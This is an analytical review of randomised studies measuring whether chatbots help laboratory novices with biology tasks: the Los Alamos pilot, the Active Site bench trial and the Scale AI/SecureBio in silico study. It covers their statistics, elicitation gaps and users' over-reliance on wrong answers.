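A trial can report both figures if its researchers record who used the model. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), another randomised experiment with optional AI use, estimated that use was about 70 percentage points higher in the group offered an assistant than in the control group. Dividing the average gain by that difference gives the gain among people who used AI because they were offered it, provided the offer didn't affect anyone else's results. For example, an average gain of 0.7 points would mean a gain of about one point among those people. Comparing users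 with non-users would be less reliable, because they weren't assigned to those groups at random.

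## The Los Alamos laboratory pilot

RAND and OpenAI graded only written work. At Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, researchers watched ten beginners attempt a real laboratory procedure, five of them with ChatGPT. They published the results in December 2025 as *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. Ethan Romero-Severson and his three co-authors use "real uplift" to mean an improvement in what an unskilled person can do at the bench, rather than what they can describe on paper. The pilot is too small to measure real uplift, but it is one of the few published accounts of how novices behave with a chatbot and unfamiliar laboratory equipment.

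### Three days at the bench

The participants were laboratory employees who had never worked in a wet lab. The researchers randomly assigned five to use only the internet and five to use ChatGPT o1 as well, a model that reasons through a problem before answering. The ChatGPT group typed their questions, and the researchers encouraged them to use "deep research", a mode in which the model searches the web and writes a long report.

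The task was to put a ready-made piece of DNA into harmless bacteria, get the bacteria to make a precursor of insulin, and prepare a sample that a machine could test for the protein. It took about three days, and each day's work depended on the previous day's. Anyone who failed could try again.

Three of the five people with ChatGPT completed all three days on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. Most failures came on day two, which stopped two of the five ChatGPT users and three of the four internet users who reached it.

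The paper's text and table don't fully agree about the second attempts. According to the text, one more internet participant succeeded on the retry, which would bring the total to two, but the total is given as three. In the table, two more people finished, but the final test found the protein in only one of their samples. The text may have mixed the number of people who finished with the number whose protein was confirmed. One of the ChatGPT users who finished on the first attempt also had no confirmed protein.

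| Result | ChatGPT and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three days, first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Protein confirmed, first attempt | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished all three days, within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Protein confirmed, within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The difference matters because the paper defines success as detecting the protein. By that definition, the ChatGPT group had one more success than the internet group on the first attempt, not two, and still had one more after the retries. Two of the four internet participants who retried started from day two, while both ChatGPT users who retried repeated day one as well.

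### Why ten people can't settle the size of the effect

If ChatGPT made no difference and the same four people would have finished on the first attempt in either group, random assignment would still have put at least three of them in the ChatGPT group about 26% of the time. The other rows of the table are even weaker evidence. Each has an odd number of successes, so the groups could not tie, and the ChatGPT group would come out ahead half the time by chance.

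The risk ratio for finishing on the first attempt is 3, but by the usual approximation its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.45 to 20. With five people per group, one group would need at least four more successes than the other for the difference to be statistically significant. If ChatGPT tripled the success rate from 20% to 60%, a trial of this size would show a difference that large only about one time in seven. Hong and colleagues calculated when planning their much larger bench trial that they needed about 75 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 40%.

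The results are consistent with uplift, as Romero-Severson and colleagues say, but they are also consistent with no uplift at all. Los Alamos National Laboratory's own summary, *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), is less careful and presents the findings as showing ways that AI can improve novices' skills.

The task may also have been too easy. Three of the five internet participants eventually finished, which left little room for ChatGPT to help. An eight-person bench trial from 2024, described in Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), had the same problem. Even people with only the internet did surprisingly well, and the company saw no sign of uplift. When most people can manage without a model, a small gap between the groups is no reason to suspect that participants used the model badly. Romero-Severson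 and colleagues suggest making such tasks harder by limiting the time or leaving out some of the supplies.

### Voice, video and the red button

While preparing the study, the researchers asked volunteers to try a version of ChatGPT that worked with speech and video as well as text. OpenAI, which collaborated on the project, had originally planned to test its GPT-4o model this way with both experts and novices. R&D World reported that the company expected people unfamiliar with laboratories to be able to show the equipment to the camera instead of describing it in writing.

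A camera could help a lot with poor prompting, because beginners often don't know the name of the device in front of them and can't use it in a question. If showing the device to the chatbot on camera had solved the problem, some of the apparent lack of biological knowledge would have been due to the limits of typed questions.

But the volunteers generally found the interface distracting and went back to text. Some said the model interrupted them with questions too often, and others disliked its voice or struggled to give the camera a good view of the bench. The researchers had given them only general instructions, and they describe the interface as less refined than those of public products. These difficulties seem likely to fade with practice and better design, although the paper doesn't report how long anyone persisted with voice and video.

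The model also made errors that neither practice with the interface nor better-phrased questions would have prevented. Its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button on equipment that had none, which the researchers came to call the "red-button problem".

A beginner can see that a button is missing, but many other errors in biology show up only the next morning, when nothing has grown. By then a beginner can't easily tell whether the instructions were wrong or they followed them badly. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary by a University of Virginia researcher trained in a wet lab, argues that a confident mistake does more damage at the bench than in a written test because it can waste hours and encourage unsafe improvisation.

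Such mistakes could also make people trust the model less afterwards. A volunteer who has looked for several nonexistent buttons has good reason to doubt the next instruction, even if it is correct. Rejecting a correct instruction would be under-reliance, but caused by experience with the model rather than unfamiliarity. The paper doesn't report whether this happened.

Switching to o1 with deep research seemed to solve the red-button problem. The switch changed both the model and the interface, so the improvement could have come from a better model or from no longer asking the model to interpret video. Models have also improved at reading images since then. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), they first outperformed experts in mid-2025 on troubleshooting questions that combined laboratory images with text written to resemble a novice's request for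 help. The test did not involve real novices, who may take worse photographs or leave out important details.

### Answers that were too long

In the final version of the study, participants instead complained that o1's answers contained too much detail, and that searching them for the useful parts slowed the work. RAND's teams, by contrast, had struggled with a model that gave its useful material in small pieces.

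The researchers may have contributed to this by encouraging participants to use deep research, since a long report is inconvenient for someone who is mid-procedure and needs only the next step. An experienced chatbot user would probably have asked for a shorter answer, or for one step at a time. The paper doesn't report whether anyone did. If nobody did, this is the pilot's best example of a problem caused by unfamiliarity, and it would be easy to fix because the request requires no knowledge of biology. However, a shorter answer might leave out something essential, and a novice might not notice.

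It isn't clear that the long answers caused anyone to fail. Reading them took time, but the ChatGPT group still did at least as well as the internet group on every measure in the table. In a study with a strict time limit, the same reading could have kept participants from finishing.

### Help from the staff

When participants said they were stuck, an expert offered to help. Sometimes the expert helped them write another prompt without directly telling them the next step. Anyone who couldn't continue also got brief guidance before a second attempt. The aim was to get everyone as far through the procedure as possible, which is sensible in a pilot meant to find out where people run into trouble.

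Letting stuck participants get help from an expert hides much of the behaviour that would show whether people use chatbots badly. A vague question, a missing follow-up or a decision to give up matters most when someone is stuck. Someone who would have asked a poor question and then abandoned the task might instead have asked a better one with the expert's help. The ChatGPT group's success rate therefore partly measures how well people do with both a chatbot and a human coach.

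The staff's help could have biased the comparison in either direction. It may have raised the ChatGPT group's results by improving their prompts, but the staff also helped the internet group, which may have narrowed the gap. For this reason, Romero-Severson and colleagues warn against taking the internet group's success at face value. They don't report how much help each group received, so nobody can correct for it.

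A detailed record of the experts' help with prompts could have been some of the study's best evidence. Each time an expert reworded a prompt, the same model got a better question about the same problem, so comparing its two answers would help to separate poor prompting from model error. The changes would also help to show what had held the participant back. If the expert added a biological fact that the participant could not have known, the obstacle was a lack of knowledge, which practice with chatbots would not fix. Practice might help, though, if the expert added something the participant could see but had not mentioned, such as the appearance of a sample.

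The paper also doesn't report how much experience the participants had with chatbots, so the pilot can't show whether experienced users needed less help or were more likely to finish. The paper recommends that future studies record participants' individual characteristics as fully as ethics rules allow, partly because younger and older people may use AI differently.

### Observation as a main outcome

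Romero-Severson and colleagues were surprised by how much they learned from watching people, and argue that observations of users should count as much as success rates. They think formal hypothesis tests aren't useful in these studies because people vary too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and because success is too hard to measure. In their view, nobody currently needs a single yes-or-no verdict from an uplift trial, and it would be more useful to know how a model changes what people do, because this can show where to put safeguards. For example, after seeing how much the equipment instructions confused people, they suggested that models could refuse to give specific directions for operating common biological laboratory equipment.

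A bench study can take months, so Romero-Severson and colleagues also propose running a few large studies to find out exactly where models help, then turning those situations into simulated tests for later models.

For these studies, they advise having several observers independently record what participants do, without guessing what participants are thinking. They also suggest counting the mistakes at each stage and letting people who fail one stage attempt the next. The pilot falls short of this standard because it describes what participants "generally reported" but gives no counts, so readers can't tell whether the long answers slowed down two people or all five.

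The main objection is that observation can't replace a comparison. Differences between people are a reason to run formal tests with large randomised groups rather than abandon them. Watching only one group can also be misleading. Two of the five ChatGPT users failed on day two, but the internet users failed at that stage more often, so it may simply have been the hardest part of the task. Someone observing only the ChatGPT users might have blamed the long answers instead. Likewise, the time they spent reading those answers matters only in comparison with the time the internet users spent reading search results.

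The paper's rule for choosing a sample size has the same weakness. The rule sets the size of the group with AI at roughly the inverse of the chance that an attacker would give up after a failure. If that chance is 1%, the group needs about 100 people, so that researchers might see a success that happens only once in 100 attempts. Even then, they would have about a 37% chance of seeing no such success. If they did see one, they would still need a similar internet group to know whether it would have happened without the model.

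Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that larger studies are better, and they don't propose abandoning comparisons. The Virginia commentary welcomes their observations but calls for larger laboratory studies that measure more than whether people pass or fail. The disagreement is mostly about how much weight to give a formal test of the difference between groups.

In internal studies, the UK AI Security Institute found that novices with an LLM could succeed at difficult wet-lab tasks, and that those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. The institute did not publish the number of participants or the design of these studies. Asking more questions may help, but more determined people may both ask more and succeed more often, and people who get further also have more to ask about. Researchers could separate these explanations by encouraging a randomly chosen group of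 LLM users to ask more follow-up questions. The pattern may not be general, since Hong and colleagues found no clear link between how heavily people used LLMs and whether they succeeded at growing cells.

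## The Active Site trial with 153 laboratory novices

The Los Alamos pilot had ten participants, and its experts stepped in when people got stuck. In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran a bench trial in which 153 novices worked for eight weeks without human help. Hong and colleagues found that participants with chatbots were no more likely than the others to complete the main sequence of tasks. The researchers also recorded how much participants used the models, how experienced they were with chatbots and what they thought of the help, so the trial tests the unfamiliarity explanation more directly than the earlier studies did.

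### Eight weeks without a teacher

Most participants were undergraduates from the Boston area. About half studied a biological subject, but the trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. On a 30-point survey of laboratory experience, 84% scored 10 or less.

The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to the LLM arm and 76 to the internet arm. After a warm-up task in measuring small volumes of liquid, participants had three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and using cells to produce a harmless virus. These represented the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The fifth task was measuring the amount of RNA in a sample.

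Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. Staff assessed their samples without knowing which arm each came from.

Participants in the LLM arm could switch freely among the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests. A model's training can still lead it to refuse, but refusals are a much less likely explanation for the trial's results than for those of RAND's exercise, where teams went back to Google search because models refused their requests.

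Before random assignment, all participants took four hours of chatbot training. It covered writing prompts, using images and documents, and guarding against false answers. The exercises used general scenarios close to biology, and the training included no examples from the study's own tasks.

### Four successes against five

Four of the 77 people in the LLM arm (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet arm (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, but the confidence interval was wide, ranging from a three-quarters reduction in the success rate to a rate 2.6 times as high.

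| Task | LLM arm | Internet arm | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

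The clearest sign of uplift came in cell culture, where the LLM arm led by about 14 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.059 from a one-sided test that looked only for a benefit. Among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, the lead was 17 points and the p-value 0.025. This second comparison is less trustworthy because leaving people out after random assignment can unbalance the arms, although each arm still had 64 people. Half of the LLM arm had succeeded at cell culture by about day 31, while the internet arm took until day 45 to reach the same point.

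The LLM arm's lead in virus production partly reflects its lead in cell culture, because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt to produce the virus. Among those who had succeeded, 14 of 53 (26%) in the LLM arm produced the virus, compared with 9 of 42 (21%) in the internet arm. About half of the gap in the table therefore arose because more people in the LLM arm reached the task.

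After the results were in, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a single statistical model. The model treats the tasks as related, so the many successes in cell culture help make the estimates more precise for tasks where few people succeeded. It also accounts for differences in participants' ability. The model estimates that LLM access multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (A credible interval is the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, if the statistical model is right.) The estimated probability of any benefit is about 86%. A 1.42-fold increase would raise a success rate of 20% to 28%, which is useful to the person doing the task but far less than the benchmark scores had led many people to expect.

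The researchers also split the last four tasks into 22 steps, counting the start of each task as its first step. The share of participants who reached a given step was higher in the LLM arm for 21 of them, all but the final step of cloning. This pattern is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so a small early lead can carry through the rest without more help from the model. A separate analysis of how far each person got estimated the probability of a real benefit at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

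### How few successes left the main question open

Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet arm to complete the core tasks. Only 6.6% did, which left the trial with little statistical power on its main outcome. With five successes in the internet arm, the LLM arm would have needed about 13 for a statistically significant result. If the models had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had just over a one-in-three chance of detecting the effect. It would have had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%.

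Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary of the trial, notes that one or two lucky participants could swing the main result. Successes also clustered in the same people. If success at cloning were unrelated to success at virus production, about two people in each arm would have completed all three core tasks. Four people in one arm and five in the other did, presumably because some participants were good at all of the tasks. The main result therefore depended heavily on which arm happened to get a few unusually able people.

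The success rate was lower than experts and forecasters had predicted. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the results before anyone knew them. The median forecast across all 77 was 12% for the internet arm and 27% for the LLM arm. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were closest, at 8% and 16%.

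The forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices with chatbots would succeed, since four successes in 77 fits a true rate of up to about 13%, not the 27% they predicted. It is less certain that they overestimated the models' relative contribution, because their predicted increase from 12% to 27% is a ratio of 2.25, which is inside the trial's confidence interval. They also expected too much of the internet arm, which had no chatbots, so part of their mistake was underestimating how hard the work is for beginners.

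### Images, tokens and fading confidence

Three findings from the trial appear to support the unfamiliarity explanation. The most discussed is that 40% of the LLM arm never uploaded an image, although everyone had received training that covered image tools. A chatbot may be able to help a novice who uploads a photograph of a cell culture or an unlabelled machine that they don't know how to describe.

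The 40% figure is probably a little too high, because the researchers could count uploads only to OpenAI's and Google's models. Anthropic's models accounted for about a quarter of all use, but its data did not include uploads, so some participants may have sent all their photographs to Claude without being counted.

Total use also varied, from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. Some of the lowest totals may come from people who left or attended irregularly, since 13 of the 77 did not meet the attendance requirement. On average, though, participants in the LLM arm used their chatbots often, sending 23 prompts a day, or about one every ten minutes.

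For the third record, the researchers asked the LLM arm in weeks 2 and 8 how much the models were helping, and asked the internet arm, which could not use them, how much they would have helped. Over those six weeks, confidence in the models fell in the LLM arm and rose in the internet arm.

The participants' falling opinion of the chatbots does not fit easily with the idea that inexperience was the main obstacle. By week 8 they had spent well over 100 hours in a laboratory with the models available. If they had been learning to get more out of the models, their opinion should have risen or at least held steady. However, a participant who had lost faith in a chatbot might well have started to ignore correct answers, which would be under-reliance.

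The two arms reported similar effort and frustration throughout, so Hong and colleagues attribute the fall to the models' limitations rather than the difficulty of the work. That is plausible, but some of the fall may only reflect high initial expectations fading. Early in the trial, participants in both arms had rated LLMs at about 3.8 to 4 out of 5 for usefulness and 3.8 for ease of use. People who found chatbots difficult or pointless from the start would have given lower ratings.

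### What heavier and more experienced users gained

If poor use of chatbots caused the null result, participants who used them well should have done better. Hong and colleagues checked this for cell culture, the only later task with enough successes to analyse.

The researchers found no clear link between how much participants used the models and whether they succeeded. Using one standard deviation more tokens per session was associated with an odds ratio of 1.39 (interval 0.71 to 2.73). For someone with an average chance of success in the LLM arm, about 69%, the central estimate would mean a rise to about 75%, while the ends of the interval would mean a fall to 61% or a rise to 86%. This range is consistent with heavy use helping a great deal or being slightly harmful, and with the UK AI Security Institute's internal studies, in which people who interacted more with the model succeeded more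 often. For uploaded images, the odds ratio was 0.95 (interval 0.59 to 1.52).

Token counts are a poor measure of skill. Skilled users may need to ask less, while participants whose cells keep dying have more to ask about, so a benefit from asking good questions might not show up in the counts.

The usage measure also covered every task, while the outcome was success at only one. A participant who spent weeks pasting DNA sequences into a chatbot for the cloning task would count as a heavy user in the cell culture analysis, even if they never asked about cells.

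Prior experience with chatbots bears more directly on the unfamiliarity explanation, which predicts a larger gap between the two arms among experienced users. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign of this (P = 0.12). For each additional standard deviation of self-reported experience, the odds ratio for having access to LLMs was multiplied by 0.57 (interval 0.28 to 1.16). A figure above 1 would mean that experienced users gained more from the models, so in this sample the less experienced users seemed to gain more.

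This is weak evidence. Detecting a difference in benefit between two halves of a sample takes about four times as many people as detecting a benefit of the same size in the whole sample, and this trial already had too few people to do the latter well. Participants also reported their own experience, which need not match their skill. Everyone had taken the training, and the LLM arm then practised for eight weeks, so any initial gap between beginners and regular users may have shrunk by the time most people succeeded.

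The choice of task also matters, because a skilled questioner had less to gain in cell culture than in cloning. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, and more than half of the internet arm succeeded at it without a model. The models made many mistakes in cloning, but too few people succeeded at it to run the same analysis.

Even so, the result counts against the idea that inexperience with chatbots limited their benefit. The upper end of the interval, 1.16, is consistent with only a slightly larger benefit for experienced users. Inexperience could still explain the result on this task, but only if experience was measured poorly or the training had already made up for the lack of it.

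These data don't support the explanation based on lasting limits any better. It predicts that people who know more biology will get more out of a model, but the corresponding figure for prior biology experience was also below 1, at 0.68, and its interval of 0.34 to 1.36 leaves it far from conclusive. The trial admitted only novices, so it compared people with very little experience to people with slightly more, and could show little about the effect of real knowledge of biology.

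Nonverbal reasoning, measured with a standard test of abstract patterns, was the only personal characteristic clearly associated with success. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly twice the odds of succeeding at cell culture, and the difference was about the same with and without chatbots.

### Wrong answers in the cloning task

Cloning is the best task for distinguishing the user's mistakes from the model's. Before any lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied collection and a suitable way to join them. All of this can be done on a computer, where a chatbot should be most useful and tacit knowledge plays no part.

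Participants in the LLM arm first requested materials sooner than those in the internet arm, but their requests became correct at about the same rate. Hong and colleagues found in the transcripts that the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

The trial's original scoring made the laboratory work look like the main obstacle. Of the 60 people in the LLM arm who asked for materials, 56 asked for the right ones, but only 12 finished the task. The other 44 seemed to have known what to do but lacked the manual skill to do it.

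Rodriguez and colleagues then checked the laboratory notebooks and found that this was wrong. Many participants had requested both correct and incorrect pieces of DNA, then used the incorrect ones. In their last attempt, 27 people used pieces that could not work and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method, leaving 29 with a workable plan.

| LLM arm, cloning task | Original scoring | Scoring from notebooks |
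|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had what they needed to succeed | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success among those who could have | 21% | 41% |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had a plan in their last attempt that could not have worked, however skillfully they carried it out. The other 17 had a sound plan but failed at the bench or ran out of time. Some of the 31 would probably have failed at the bench even with a sound plan. People who chose correctly may also have been more capable in general, so their 41% success rate could be higher than the rate the whole group would have achieved with good advice.

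This puts much of the blame on the participants' plans rather than their lab technique, but a bad plan can still be the user's fault. Someone may have left the DNA sequences out of the question, or received the right answer and ignored it. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that mid-2025 models made serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and that they also coped much worse with low-quality prompts. Some of the wrong advice would therefore have reached even a careful user, and some of it came from models that needed a better prompt than the novice had written.

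Researchers could estimate the size of each share by giving the same 2025 models well-phrased versions of the 31 people's questions.

In the cloning task, much of the damage seems to have come from over-reliance, meaning that people acted on wrong answers from a chatbot. Accounts of early trials that stress unfamiliarity tend to describe users who distrust correct answers instead. Encouraging the cloning participants to trust the models more would have made matters worse. They needed a way to notice mistaken answers, such as checking them with a second model or asking the first to test its own plan. It is an open question how far a person can do that without knowing some molecular biology.

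By contrast, an *in silico* trial by Scale AI and SecureBio found that models helped novices a great deal, which supports the idea that the kind of task matters. Even in that trial, though, participants had to get correct answers out of a chatbot.

### Why participants preferred YouTube

Participants in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any individual chatbot. This could be read as a sign that they had not learned to use the models properly and fell back on a familiar website.

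The ranking may understate how much the LLM arm valued chatbots, because it compared YouTube separately with the chatbots from each of the three companies available to them. If the people who valued chatbots had split evenly among the three companies, YouTube could have come first even if chatbots as a group were more popular. Participants in that arm used LLMs more often than any single website.

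Video also has an advantage over text for some of this work. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching someone is a better way to learn to keep samples sterile, or to recognise healthy cells, than reading a description. Even a person with a lot of experience using text chatbots would therefore be sensible to ask one for the steps and then watch a video of someone performing them.

The cell culture results fit this reading. Experts had expected the task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but 55% of the internet arm succeeded without one. Free videos may have supplied much of the tacit knowledge the task was meant to test. Both arms had access to these videos, so the models would have had less to add, even for participants who used chatbots well.

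The data on video use weakly support the same conclusion. In the internet arm, each standard deviation of additional YouTube searching was associated with 1.62 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture (interval 0.99 to 2.67). In the LLM arm, the figure was 1.08 (interval 0.52 to 2.30). Perhaps people with a chatbot could get from it some of what the others got from videos. However, the difference between the arms was not statistically significant, and the people who searched more may have been more diligent.

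Forty percent of participants never uploaded an image to a chatbot. A video can show what healthy cells look like in general, but a chatbot can comment on a photograph of the participant's own cells. If mid-2025 models did this reliably, many participants missed the one kind of help that a video could not give. The trial does not support that idea, since participants who uploaded more images were not more successful, but people may have sent photographs mainly when something had already gone wrong. Righetti writes in his METR (2026) article that more data is needed to find out whether images help.

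### Paid volunteers and determined users

Some critics think the trial understated what a determined person could do with the same models. Participants received an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the study protocol. A student with a summer job may be less inclined than a committed attacker to keep asking follow-up questions or spend an evening finding out what the model can do. The rules also barred participants, however motivated, from studying the tasks outside the four-hour sessions.

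The average participant attended 37 of the 39 sessions, which does not suggest a lack of commitment. Stronger motivation would also help people with only the internet, who would watch more videos and repeat failed steps more often, so it would increase uplift only if it helped people with chatbots more. That could easily be true, because getting a good answer from a chatbot can take persistence, but the trial did not vary pay or motivation and so did not test this.

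The criticism of the training is easier to support. Four hours of general advice is very little preparation for eight weeks of work. Participants learned that image tools exist, but not how to use them in a laboratory. A short demonstration with a photograph of a cell culture might have helped more than another hour on prompts. Hong and colleagues say that using the models well may require more prompting skill than participants had or developed, and they recommend stronger and more frequent training in future trials.

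They also warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that could happen with leading models. They expect novices to become better at getting help from LLMs as people grow more familiar with them and interfaces improve. Righetti adds that it can take months for other developers to build tools that make a new model more useful, so a trial that begins soon after a model's release will not include them. In this trial, for example, participants had access to GPT-5 only in the second half of the study and to Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last week.

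Other features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified some of the tasks, and let people attempt them separately, without using their own products from one stage in the next. These features helped both arms, so they affected how many people succeeded more than how much the models contributed. Righetti says nobody yet knows whether trials like this one overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

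Active Site intends to repeat the study as models and users change. Righetti would like trials of this depth about twice a year. He puts the cost of the first at $1.9 million and says that finding people who can run one is harder than paying for it. A repeat could also examine the role of the user by keeping one of the 2025 models for some participants, or by giving a randomly chosen part of the LLM arm much longer training on laboratory examples.

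After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed predicted that 7% of the LLM arm would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat with newer models, and 11% in 2030. They did so before Rodriguez and colleagues reported that about half of those who attempted the cloning task had worked from a plan that could not succeed.

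## The Scale AI and SecureBio study, where models alone often beat assisted novices

Many of the Active Site volunteers had gone wrong before they began lab work, because the cloning plans they had made with chatbots could not work. Researchers at SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that produces training data and tests for AI models, studied this kind of desk work on its own. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices hard biology problems to solve at a computer, with or without LLMs. The novices with LLMs did much better than those with only the internet, but on several tests they did worse than the models did alone.

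Unlike RAND and OpenAI, Zhang and colleagues reported how their models scored alone on the participants' tasks, so their study measures the elicitation gap.

### Two groups of novices

The 57 participants reported little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They formed two cohorts that did different work.

Ten people, most with degrees in subjects such as English, film or psychology, answered written questions from six tests over two months. They alternated, using LLMs for one question and only the internet for the next, so an unusually able person would raise the scores of both arms. The other 47 had backgrounds in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), could program in Python, and worked on longer tasks that involved coding. Most of them did only one task, in a randomly assigned arm.

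Participants in the LLM arm could use several models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and compare the models' answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled about a third of all messages. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through the study, and only 11% of participants used it.

The 13-hour limit usually mentioned in descriptions of the study applied to only one task, a long design exercise in virology. Most of the written questions had a limit of 90 minutes. Every half hour, participants recorded their best answer so far and how confident they were in it.

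Chatbots were probably not new to these participants. Some had worked on prompt engineering or on evaluating language models. Zhang and colleagues describe the participants as ranging from STEM students to expert red teamers, who test AI systems by trying to make them misbehave. The ten people who answered the written questions also got plenty of practice during the study, since each answered roughly 20 to 40 of them with an LLM, judging by the number of questions.

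This makes unfamiliarity a weaker explanation here than in the 2023 trials. However, Zhang and colleagues do not report scores by level of experience, or whether the ten came closer to the models' own scores over the two months. The second comparison would help test whether participants use the models better with practice.

### What an odds ratio of 4.16 means

The main result was an odds ratio of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) in favour of the LLM arm. After adjusting for variability, Zhang and colleagues estimated accuracy at about 5% without LLMs and over 17% with them.

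They describe this as novices being 4.16 times more accurate, and *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, repeats the claim as "roughly 4x". That misreads the odds ratio. A success rate of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of about 0.219, and the matching success rate is

0.219 ÷ 1.219 = 0.18,

or about 18%. Accuracy therefore rose about three and a half times. The mistake is small because success was rare in the internet arm. With a starting point of 5%, the confidence interval corresponds to an accuracy between 12% and 27% in the LLM arm.

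The LLM arm led on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about troubleshooting laboratory work, it scored 27.7% against the control arm's 5.1%. On a similar test about human pathogens, it scored 41.3% against 10.4%. The widest gap was on one of the coding tasks, at 77.8% against 16.7%, but only about 15 people attempted it. Those averages could mean that seven of nine people succeeded in the LLM arm and one of six in the control arm.

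The blog post *Novice Uplift?* objects that the multiplier hides how little the novices achieved, since 17% is still a low score. That is a fair warning about the headline, but the scoring was also harsh. On three of the written tests, a question listed several statements and participants had to mark every correct one, so one mistake lost the whole question. Someone guessing at random among five statements would be right one time in 32. Biology experts scored only 22.2% on the virology test, less than the novices with LLMs.

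Novices with LLMs beat the experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no LLM, while the novices had up to 90 minutes, so the result is better evidence of what the models can supply than of what the novices had learned.

*Novice Uplift?* also attributes its finding of large uplift, where earlier studies found little or none, more to generous time limits than to better models. The 13-hour task fits that explanation poorly, because it was the only one on which the LLM arm did not lead. The LLM arm averaged 53.4% and the internet arm 58.2%, which is not a clear difference. Everyone had received the central scientific paper for that task, so people without an LLM did not have to find it, and a chatbot adds less when the user already has the right document.

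More time with the models did seem to help. On most of the tests, scores in the LLM arm rose between half-hourly checkpoints, while scores in the internet arm hardly moved. This suggests that the first reply on these tasks was often not the best one available.

### How far the novices fell short

The elicitation gaps were clearest on two written tests, one on molecular biology and one called LAB-Bench. LAB-Bench is a public test of practical research skills, such as working with DNA sequences and recalling the scientific literature. The table gives average scores as a share of full marks.

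| Test | Novices with LLMs | Model alone | Elicitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 0.253 | 0.492 (best model) | 0.239 |
| LAB-Bench | 0.422 | 0.633 (best model) | 0.211 |
| Human pathogens | 0.413 | 0.411 (average model) | −0.002 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.278 | 0.211 (best model) | −0.067 |

On the molecular biology test, the best model answered about 49% of the questions correctly and the assisted novices about 25%, so the novices missed at least about half of the questions the model got right. On LAB-Bench, they missed at least a third of the questions the model got right.

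The all-or-nothing scoring makes the molecular biology gap look wider than the underlying difference in knowledge. Suppose each question had five statements and mistakes on them were independent. A score of 49% would then require judging about 87% of the statements correctly, and 25% would require about 76%. A user who copied a model's answer but changed one correct judgment to a wrong one would lose as much credit as someone who ignored the model completely.

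These gaps depend on the answers of ten people, because only the small non-STEM cohort took the written tests. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the larger gap. If the novices gave only 40 assisted answers on the molecular biology test, the 95% interval around their score would run from about 12% to 39%, well below the model's 49%. But answers from the same person tend to be similar, so the true uncertainty is wider, and ten employees of one company may have shared habits that other users lack. Most of them were hourly staff with no bonus for right answers. Zhang and colleagues note that this gave participants little reason to cheat, but it also gave them little reason to try for a better score.

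The models' own scores are much easier to measure precisely, because researchers can rerun a model on the same test many times and no human trial can be repeated that way. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran 27 models ten times each on eight biology tests.

### The tests without a gap

On the human pathogen test, the novices scored 0.413, and the average score across models was 0.411. The best model must have scored at least that average and probably beat the novices here too.

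The tie suggests a simple explanation for part of the gap. Over many questions, someone who picks a model at random and copies its answers will get the average model's score. To match the best model, a user has to know which model is best or recognise which of several conflicting answers is right, and the novices could not easily do either. The gaps on molecular biology and LAB-Bench would also be smaller than those in the table if they were measured against the average model.

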